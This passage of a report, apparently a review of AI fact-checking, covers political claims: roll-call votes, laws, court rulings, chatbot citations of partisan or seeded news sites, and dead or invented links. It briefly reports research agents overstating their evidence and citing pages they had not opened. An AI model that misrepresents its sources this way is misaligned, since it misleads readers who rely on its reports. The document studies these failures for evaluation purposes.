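| Claims | 79 | 68 |
| Relevant bills or tables that the database contained | 56.8% | 91.0% |
| Found by searching with the whole claim | 14.3% | 65.3% |
| Found by searching with the frame element | 16.5% | 72.6% |
| Correct verdicts, GPT-4o without data | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Correct verdicts, full system | 7.6% | 21.4% |
| Correct verdicts where it found relevant evidence | 20.7% | 42.9% |

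The system identified 97.5% of the members correctly but rarely found the bill. Searching with the frame element helped a little, though the samples are too small to say how much. The 7.6% on votes is only six correct verdicts. Even with relevant evidence, the system did no better than random guessing among five labels, which would be right 20% of the time. Some of the OECD verdicts also rested on weak reasoning. The system rated it true that the United States is the only industrialised country without universal healthcare after listing ten countries that have it, which doesn't show that all the others do.

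One of the paper's examples suggests why bills are so hard to find. For a claim about Senator Chuck Grassley's vote against "the debt ceiling bill", the system retrieved the Promoting Physical Activity for Americans Act and marked it irrelevant, even though Congress had replaced that bill's text in October 2021 and used it to raise the debt ceiling. A newer model that can search and read the final text might avoid this mistake, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with such a model.

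### Three votes on military pay

In April 2026, Jay Collins, a candidate for governor of Florida, said that his rival, US Representative Byron Donalds, had voted "against three pay raises for military service members", including the largest in 22 years. Putterman (2026) checked this claim for PolitiFact in *Florida governor’s race*.

The Agent is easy to identify, but no bill is called a military pay raise. The raises were part of the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual package thousands of pages long. Donalds voted against it in December 2022, December 2023 and December 2025. The House clerk's records list the first vote under H. Res. 1512, a resolution, and the last under S. 1071. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) describes S. 1071 as a bill to disinter a man's remains from a Texas veterans' cemetery, because Congress had put the defence package into that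 unrelated bill and the vote records kept the old title. LegiScan's *US SB1071* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows the new title next to the old summary. A title search for "military pay" would miss this bill. The database that Devasier and colleagues used ends in January 2023, so it could contain only the first of the three votes.

The right records support each part of the claim. Donalds voted against three bills that each included a raise, and the 5.2% raise in the 2023 bill was the largest in over 20 years. But he voted for the package in 2021 and 2024, when it also included raises. Three days before the 2023 vote, he publicly objected to a surveillance law in the package. That objection is better evidence of his reasons than the explanations he and his campaign gave in 2026, after the attack. The 5.2% raise also matched the automatic increase that federal law ties to private-sector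 wages, so service members would probably have received it without the bill.

PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False because it gives the impression that Donalds opposed the raises. The three roll calls alone would support the claim, so a system should also check other years, as it should with cherry-picked statistics. It should report that he voted against three defence bills with pay raises and for two others. A reader can check those votes without knowing his motives. Collins was still making the accusation in June, when PolitiFact checked it again. By then a system could have found the answer in the published fact-check.

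### Procedural votes, amendments and bundled bills

The House and Senate vote on much more than whether to pass a bill. They held at least six votes on S. 1071 alone in December 2025, according to the Senate, LegiScan, the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, December 10th, 2025* (2025) and the Congressional Record (2025), the official transcript of Congress.

| Chamber | What members voted on | Result |
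|---|---|---|
| House | Ending debate on the rules for considering this and other bills | 216–210 |
| House | Sending the bill back to committee | Failed |
| House | Passing the bill | 312–112 |
| Senate | Taking up the House's version | 75–22 |
| Senate | Limiting debate | 76–20 |
| Senate | Accepting the House's version | 77–20 |

A senator who opposed the bill at every vote could seem to have voted against one pay raise three times. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, counts this way in *Gary Peters Falsely Claims He 'Never Voted Against a Pay Raise'*, where three votes in each of two years become six votes against pay raises.

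Legislators can also vote one way on a procedural motion and the other way on the bill itself. A 2026 advertisement said that Senator Susan Collins of Maine had "voted to support Donald Trump" on a huge cut to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. FactCheck.org's *Collins Did Not ‘Support’ OBBBA’s Medicaid Cuts, as Democratic Ad Claims* explains that she voted to begin debate on the bill and, three days later, against passing it. If she had voted against beginning debate, the result would have been a 50–50 tie, which the vice president was there to break, though Maine's Democrats called her vote decisive. A checker should give both votes and say what each one decided.

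Votes on sending a bill back to committee can also be misrepresented. Representative Norcross moved to send S. 1071 back to committee and submitted an amendment with his motion to protect collective bargaining at the Defense Department, according to the record on GovInfo, the government's archive of official publications. An opponent could describe a vote against that motion as a vote against unions. In 2021, an advertisement similarly accused Representative Carolyn Bourdeaux of voting against defence aid for Israel. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Washington Insider* found that she had voted on whether to send a bill about security at the Capitol back to committee.

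It can be hard to tell what a vote on an amendment was about. The Senate Budget Committee's *Roll Call Vote* (2026) reports the defeat of "Gallego amendment #5813" without saying what the amendment would have done, so a system has to find its text elsewhere. Votes on amendments can also leave a one-sided record. In September 2025 Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska voted to set aside an amendment that would have released the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. FactCheck.org's *Alaska Senate Candidates Attempt to Link Each Other to Epstein* notes that two months later the Senate passed, by unanimous consent, a separate bill to release the files. That procedure produces no roll call, so a database of roll calls would show Sullivan's vote against the amendment but not that he let the later bill pass.

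A bill can also force members to accept or reject unrelated measures together. In July 2026 a post on X said that 198 Democrats had voted against banning members of Congress from trading stocks. In *Democrats Voted Against Stock Trading Ban Bill*, a Lead Stories fact-check, Payne (2026) found that the bill also required voters to show photo identification. The roll call can't show which part a member objected to. Thomas Massie, a Republican who voted for the bill, said his party had added the ID requirement so that Democrats would vote no.

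Local government records often lack a field for the type of vote. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a language model and a research assistant each read transcripts of council meetings. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a vote had occurred, but only 90% of the time on whether it was procedural or final.

A verdict that no vote took place needs a date because a later vote can make it outdated. In August 2025, the North Dakota News Cooperative answered "No" in *Did North Dakota lawmakers vote against releasing the Epstein files?* (2025). Three weeks later, it added an update because both of the state's senators had just voted to set aside an amendment on releasing the files.

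### Laws and court rulings

Checking what a law says can mean reading its definitions, its exceptions and other laws it refers to. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They asked several legal research systems 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance in US states, and marked the answers against a survey that took government lawyers more than six months to compile.

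| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" to everything | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Best general RAG system from an earlier study | 66% |
| STARA | 83% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% |

STARA, which some of the same researchers had developed, reads each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections. It gave 181 "yes" answers that the survey contradicted, but STARA was right in 135 of these cases because the lawyers had missed a provision. The survey is an official report, but it is a secondary source on state law. The researchers could find its mistakes because STARA cites the section behind each "yes". They did not correct the other systems' scores in the same way, so the 92% is not comparable with those. In a smaller check, however, only 5 of 47 "yes" answers from Westlaw AI that the survey contradicted were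 right.

STARA's real mistakes show how a genuine quotation from a law can mislead. It cited a Michigan benefit formula that is still printed in the code but applies only to claims from before October 2000. It also missed rules that some states had put in regulations instead of statutes. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes the same problem in Greece. A language model compared ministers' promises with the text of three laws, and its most common finding was that the law left the matter to a later ministerial decision. Experts have not yet checked the model's findings, but the statute alone can't settle a claim that a law "guarantees" something if the details are in a decree.

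Claims that a bill lacks something are harder to check than claims about what it contains, because a provision missing from one section may appear in another. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system for asking questions about AI bills that accepts such a claim only if its sources cover enough of the bill to establish the absence. When Chae, Yeom and Park (2026) tested models on fire-safety regulations in *Beyond Case Law*, those with specialist training were more likely to invent an answer when the evidence lacked the key provision.

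Court rulings can also stop being valid. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 everyday claims about US Supreme Court rulings, each labeled supported, refuted or overruled. A language model wrote the claims from summaries of 3,299 cases on Oyez, a website about the court, and people reviewed the 500 claims used for testing.

GPT-4o chose the right label for 60.0% of the test claims from memory and 57.4% with web search. Putta and colleagues conclude that unrestricted search made it worse, but the difference is only 13 claims. The prompt also listed the cases the model could cite, and the scoring penalised it when search led it to cite others. Both scores are only slightly better than the 56% it would get by answering "supported" every time. The model was worse at naming the cases that justified its verdict, with an average recall of at most 0.23. Training a small retriever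 on the rest of the claims raised the share of relevant cases in its top five results from 54% to 79%.

The "overruled" label needs care because the researchers confirmed that a later case had overturned an earlier one by checking whether the later case ended in "reversed" or a similar outcome. That word normally means that the Supreme Court reversed a lower court, not its own precedent. Human review should have caught such errors in the test claims, but not in the training set. The benchmark also ignores laws that Congress passed to undo a ruling. A checker who relies on Oyez reads a summary instead of the court's opinion.

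### What a report finds, assumes and quotes

A passage-level citation gives the exact words that support a statement and their location in the document, such as the page or section. To produce one, a system has to keep these details when it splits the document into chunks. An ordinary program can then check that the quoted words appear there. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that mechanically compares exact claims, such as numbers, with the source. It sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which is given only the claim and the cited passage.

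A correct quotation can still misrepresent a report. Suppose auditors publish a report on a job-training scheme with these invented passages:

| Page | Passage | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | "Of the participants we traced, 31% had a job after a year." | A finding |
| 15 | "If enrolment stays at its current level, costs will reach 40 million by 2030." | A projection that rests on an assumption |
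| 18 | "The ministry told us the scheme had created 9,000 jobs." | Someone else's claim |

A system that checks claims about government reports needs to record who makes each statement in a report and under what conditions. For example, a minister might say "auditors found that the scheme created 9,000 jobs" and cite page 18, where the auditors only report what the ministry told them. A program that only looks for matching words would find them on that page without detecting that the figure came from the ministry. The system should also read the surrounding pages, since the auditors may reject the ministry's figure on the next page. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses a related safeguard, a report format that keeps the source passage separate from the model's claims about it.

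Budget estimates need similar care. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of US legislation, projected that the Medicaid changes Susan Collins voted against would increase the number of uninsured people by 7.5 million. A politician who says that 7.5 million people "have lost" their insurance is presenting a forecast as something that has already happened. To check the claim, a system would have to cite the estimate, the period it covers and its main assumptions.

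No published test appears to measure how well models check claims against budget estimates or audit reports. The closest evidence concerns research agents, which read many documents and write a report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used language models to compare the conclusions of seven agents with the documents they cited. Every agent materially overstated the evidence in at least 22% of its conclusions, and one had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

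### Which records a reader can open

American roll calls are among the easiest political records to cite. Each Senate vote has its own page and a version in XML, a format that software can read. *119th Congress > House > Vote 635* (2026), a page in the academic database Voteview, also has its own address, but it carries a warning that official sources may still change recent votes. Records in other countries can be much harder to use. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to program a web browser to download Greek laws as PDFs from a portal that blocks simpler tools. For *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025), researchers had to manually extract and reconcile votes from several sources.

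| Source | How to cite it | Text for software |
|---|---|---|
| US House and Senate votes | Congress, session and vote number | Yes |
| Congressional Record | Volume and page | Yes, with page numbers in the text |
| US state laws | Section number | Usually, but expired rules may remain |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Volume and page | Mostly PDFs |
| US budget-office and audit reports | Publication or report number | Mostly PDFs |
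| Greek laws | Law number and official gazette issue | PDFs in several columns |
| Greek parliamentary debates | Date of the session | Word files |

A citation to a bill also needs to specify the version. S. 1071 kept its number when Congress turned it into the defence package, so a reader who opened the text as introduced would find a bill about a cemetery and nothing about military pay.

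## What do systems rely on when they search the open web?

Roll calls, laws and official statistics cover only what governments record, so they can't show what a candidate said at a rally last night or whether a viral photograph of a protest is genuine. A system that searches the open web can look for evidence on almost anything, often within hours of the event. Search can also make a large difference to accuracy, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in VeriTaS. But it offers less control over quality than a curated collection, because anyone can publish a web page and a search engine's ranking largely determines which pages reach the model's prompt.

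NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news, and its audits show both effects. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and repeated the false claim in 18% of cases. A year later, with access to live search, they answered every question and repeated the false claim 35% of the time. The remaining answers, which presumably rejected the falsehood, rose from 51% to 65%. Answering more questions explains only part of the increase in errors, because the share of given answers that repeated a falsehood also rose, from 26% (18 / 69) to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations. In January 2026 NewsGuard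 put the rate of repeated false claims at more than 28% across 11 tools.

### Which sites AI search systems cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, collected on a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. The conversations cover 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, a company that specialises in AI search. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which only 9% led to news sites and about 10% to social media. The table describes the news citations.

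| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited news site | Reuters (22.8%) | Indiatimes (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Share of the top 20 sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of different news sites | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Left-leaning sites | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning sites | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality sites | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Models from the same company cited largely the same outlets, with far less overlap between companies. A reader's choice of chatbot therefore affects which newsrooms supply the evidence. OpenAI's models relied on two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, for 35% of their news citations.

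Yang calls the pattern a pronounced liberal bias. He uses the same Twitter-audience score as DeVerna and colleagues and counts a site as left-leaning if it scores below −0.33. PolitiFact, at about −0.3, would fall just inside the centre, so the size of the left-leaning group depends on the cutoff. The cutoff is less likely to explain the near-absence of right-leaning sites. However, most of the questions were not about politics, and neither Yang's data nor DeVerna's can show what causes the lean.

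Users' votes give the companies little reason to improve their sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between users' preferences and the quality or leaning of the outlets. Users tended to prefer longer answers. Yang also cites an experiment in which adding citations increased people's trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid.

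Systems point to primary sources less often than they could. States United Democracy Center, an American elections organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to election questions from late 2025 and early 2026. The systems sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, although every state has one.

### Partisan sites in the 2026 election

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the audit, which NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* in September. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 24 answers from each chatbot, 168 in total. At least one such site was cited in 81 answers (48.2%). Only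 one answer described a site it cited as partisan. Another 7.7% of answers named no source in their text except a partisan site.

ChatGPT cited these sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other five in between. With 24 answers each, a chatbot that cites such sites half the time could easily score 40% or 60%, so the ranking of the middle five means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period.

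NewsGuard chose the twelve sites and built the questions around them, so the 48.2% figure probably overstates how often a voter asking an ordinary question would encounter one of the sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But two news organisations found the same problem a month later.

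NPR, the American public radio network, reported that ChatGPT used a group of websites posing as local news in its answers about competitive House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of the total (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*). When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the site.

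The *Washington Post* tested how often chatbots cited a single site, the Ballot Brief. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that one man runs the site, uses AI to write it and designed it to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from non-profit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief when the newspaper repeated the test.

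None of these three tests measured whether the answers were false. ChatGPT told the user that McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan", which may be true. The harm is that the user sees what looks like a local newspaper's judgement and gets no warning that the site exists to promote him.

### Tests with false claims

Other tests used direct questions about falsehoods. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries.

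An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

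NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary lists of links. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This was generous to the search engines, because a page with one sound link among several bad ones would pass, although a reader might not click on it. Even so, the chatbots let the false story go unchallenged less often than the lists did, while the AI summaries did so more often.

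Some answers mixed good and bad information. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

Full Fact tested chatbots at a harder time, just before it published its own fact-check of each claim. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown. In its list,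 27 of the 33 errors from before publication involved pictures or video, so the trial is weaker evidence about claims made in words.

Some answers improved after Full Fact published its fact checks. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now gave a correct answer, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. Grok's new answer no longer presented a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani as real, but it wrongly stated that he was not the mayor of New York.

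OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces instead of the products people normally use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. This objection is serious because most of the errors concern images. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. However, Google retested them only after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read when the claims were new.

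Answers can also change when the evidence stays the same. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive subjects. The more common faults were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model answered inconsistently, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

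Testing each question only once can miss this kind of fault. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering correctly each day, and the days are independent, it has only a 35% chance of being right ten days in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A system that publishes verdicts should therefore date and save both its answers and its data.

### Why the results differ

The tests seem to disagree about whether chatbots are reliable, but they asked different questions and counted different things.

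| Tester | Questions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, September | Elections, involving 12 partisan sites | Answers that cite a partisan site | 48.2% |
| NPR, October | Competitive House races | ChatGPT answers that cite one network | About half |
| *Washington Post*, October | The midterm elections | Answers that cite the Ballot Brief | 22% (ChatGPT), 75% (Copilot) |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | 15 false stories from foreign states | Chatbot answers that debunk the story | About 75% |
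| Full Fact, August | Claims it was checking, before and after it published | Major errors in five months | 39 (33 before publication) |
| Forum AI, May | News questions, including elections | Election answers with a fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Forum AI's failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The company put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the election answers failed in at least one of three ways. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The other failures involved bias or source selection, which are harder to judge objectively. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the researchers also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations,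 were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

Refusals also make chatbots harder to compare. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Most of the gap was because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is less harmful than repeating propaganda.

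The number of good pages available probably explains much of the rest. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every foreign story in the August test, and some of the stories were months old. Full Fact found most of the errors before it had published its own articles. A House race in Michigan may never get more than a few independent articles, and nobody fact-checks which candidate a site chooses to write about.

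### Data voids and deliberate seeding

A data void is a subject on which few good pages exist. A retriever returns the best matches it can find, even if all of them are poor. Suppose a system reads the top ten pages for each question. Sixteen articles from a partisan site will rarely reach the top ten for a presidential candidate who is the subject of thousands of others. For a House candidate covered by only five independent articles, the partisan articles could fill at least half of the top ten.

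Researchers disagree about whether such gaps or deliberate seeding do more to cause poor answers. Seeding means publishing pages so that AI systems will pick them up through search or as training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presents NewsGuard's case that a Moscow-based network called Pravda does this, publishing more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their articles to search engines, often mainly to reach AI models.

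The number of articles measures the network's effort but not its success. In the August test, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results listed them, yet still debunked most of the stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his working paper, AI tools made more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard similarly found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% of the time when asked in English. It attributes the difference to the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin.

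Full Fact's repeated questions come closest to an experiment, because the main change between the two rounds was often that one good page had appeared. Several chatbots then cited that page and gave corrected answers, which suggests that the lack of a good source had contributed to the original error. But the chatbots' answers may vary from day to day anyway, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims on which it published nothing.

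The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute implies, because seeding is easiest where there is a gap to fill. The Ballot Brief shows that one person can do it. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Blocking known propaganda sites works until the operators register new addresses, and the sites in NPR's test belonged to a group of 37. Publishing good pages fills a gap for every system, but someone has to pay for the reporting. A system can also decline to answer when it finds only weak sources. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. This protects users who ask those exact questions, but repeating the old test would now overstate Bing's reliability.

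### Giving the model information about its sources

When a search returns both reliable and unreliable pages, a system needs a way to choose between them. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, presented at a 2025 AI conference, Ge, Wu and colleagues turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes/no questions and searched Google for each one. For 611 claims, GPT-4 judged that the top ten pages included both supporting and opposing ones. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

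One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency repeated the report, while the BBC quoted Pogba calling it "total fake". A majority vote among the pages would fail whenever copies of a false story outnumber the denials.

The researchers took ratings of each outlet from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Where it had no rating, one version of their system had a language model search for information about the publisher and write a description, which another model converted to a score between 0 and 1. They then tried using this information at three stages:

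1. Before ranking, the system removes pages from outlets with low credibility.
2. During ranking, it adds credibility to relevance: $s = s_{\text{rel}} + \beta\, s_{\text{cred}}$, where $\beta$ sets how much credibility counts.
3. When the model writes its answer, the prompt includes a description of the outlet next to each passage.

With the second method, for example, a voter might ask whether a candidate opposed a new hospital, and the search might find three passages.

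| Passage | Relevance | Credibility | Score with β = 0 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan site on the hospital vote | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Local newspaper on the hospital vote | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| National newspaper's profile, which omits the vote | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.08 |

With β at 0.5, the local newspaper moves to the top, as it should. But the national profile also overtakes the partisan article. If the local newspaper had not covered the vote, the top result would have been this profile, which is reputable but doesn't contain the answer.

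Ge and colleagues report that information about sources, used well, significantly improved the models' verdicts. The right answer was "no" for about 80% of their questions, so a model that became more sceptical would also gain accuracy, but they also report macro F1, which guards against this. The generated descriptions can be manipulated because they come from the open web. Someone who can fill a gap with pages about a candidate can do the same with flattering pages about the site itself.

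Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again.

### How much text to put in the prompt

Adding more search results is not a reliable substitute for choosing good ones. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims along with the evidence that decides them. They placed the evidence inside an unrelated Wikipedia article about llamas, varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and moved the evidence from the start of the prompt to the end in 11 steps.

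The table shows results for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would score 0.50. The last three columns give each model's lowest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
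| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The smallest model did worse with the right evidence in the middle of a long prompt than with no evidence. The larger models were less affected, but Qwen3 32B scored lowest here when the evidence came last, so the usual advice to put evidence at either end doesn't suit every model. Across the study, accuracy generally fell as prompts grew longer, though the two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered in longer prompts.

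These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may handle 16,000 tokens without trouble. But real search results are harder to ignore than text about llamas, because they deal with the same people and events as the claim, and some of them contradict the evidence. For a system built on a small model, the safest design is to rank passages strictly, keep a few and put the best one first.

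### Who decides which sources are credible

All of these remedies require someone to judge which outlets are good, and a few private organisations supply most of the ratings. Ge and colleagues relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, and the quality scores in Yang's study combine Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings with those from NewsGuard and several other lists. NewsGuard tests the chatbots, rates the sites they cite and sells the ratings as a remedy. That is a reason to want audits from organisations with nothing to sell, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's ratings wrong. The AI companies also choose sources themselves and disclose little about how they do it.

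Leaving readers to decide which sources to trust also has problems. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. In a study that Columbia Journalism Review describes, more than a third of participants formed a good first impression of partisan sites that imitate local news, often because the design looked clean or professional. Most participants had a negative opinion by the end, partly because repeat visits showed them how rarely the sites changed, which someone who reads only a chatbot's summary would not see.

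Ratings also lag behind the appearance of new sites. The web address of the Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites that appeared during the state's Senate race, was registered on 30 May 2026, five months before the election. A system that admits only highly rated outlets would exclude it, but might also exclude small local newspapers. According to Novaknown, a local outlet, the Juneau Independent, identified the organisations behind the Alaska Independent and its Republican-aligned counterpart, the Alaska Navigator.

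Systems could avoid some of these disputes by showing who owns a source, who funds it and when it began alongside any rating. Readers can check those facts, and both parties can accept them more easily than a score. Citing the underlying record, where there is one, also helps. If an article on a partisan site reports that a senator voted against a bill and links to the roll call, the system can open and cite the roll call so that readers don't have to trust the site.

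## Can a reader confirm that the evidence supports the verdict?

A link to a roll call or an official table helps readers only if the linked page supports the verdict. The table shows four ways citations can fail, using the example of a system that answers "refuted" to the invented claim that unemployment has doubled since June 2024, when the rate was 4.1%.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The link does not work | The address given for the February 2026 release leads to an error page |
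| The source does not say what the answer attributes to it | The link opens a release about wages that contains no unemployment rate |
| The source says it, but that does not settle the claim | The release gives 5.3% for February 2026, but no cited page gives the rate for June 2024 |
| The system added the source after reaching its verdict | The model answers "refuted" from memory, then looks for a page that agrees |

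Readers can spot a dead link in seconds, and they can catch a misattributed figure by reading the cited page. They need to know something about the subject to notice that evidence is missing. They cannot tell from the finished answer whether the model found the source before or after it reached its verdict.

### Citation precision and recall

Two figures describe how well citations support an answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support from their citations. Suppose the answer about unemployment makes four statements and cites five pages:

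| Statement | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rate was 4.1% in June 2024 | June release, statistical yearbook | Both do |
| The rate was 5.3% in February 2026 | February release, news story about the debate | Only the release does |
| Both figures are seasonally adjusted | None | – |
| The number of unemployed people has not doubled either | Release about wages | No |

Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 0.6. Two of the four statements have support, so recall is 0.5. The statement about seasonal adjustment may be true, but it lowers recall because the reader cannot check it.

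A system can easily raise precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. If it cites one page that clearly supports one statement and leaves the other statements unsourced, its precision is perfect but its recall is poor. If it cites every page the search returned, recall may rise, but readers have to hunt for the relevant one. Even perfect scores on both do not show that the statements together are enough to decide the claim.

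### Dead and invented links

In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, although a Google search for each excerpt returned the article in the first three results. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the test is a poor guide to everyday error rates. The test does show that a tool can produce a convincing address for a page that does not exist.

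Later tests found lower but still substantial rates. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of links that failed to open ranged from 5.4% for GPT-4.1 to 18.5% for the research-agent version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers classed 13.3% of that agent's links as apparently invented. In a larger test on questions from 32 academic fields, about 8% of 168,021 links failed. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question on average, so a typical answer contained about four dead links.

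A reader can use an archived copy if a cited page has moved or disappeared, but not if the page never existed. A system that has to download and save each page before citing it avoids both problems. It should also record the page's final address after any redirects. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) notes that Gemini sends some of its links through a redirect service, and that when a redirect expires, only the name of the website remains.

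Automatic audits can't check everything either. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 1.27 million citations from ten models but could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages. Many of the other links may work for a human reader, because its program obeyed websites' rules against automated visitors. But a program that follows links for the reader will face the same restrictions.

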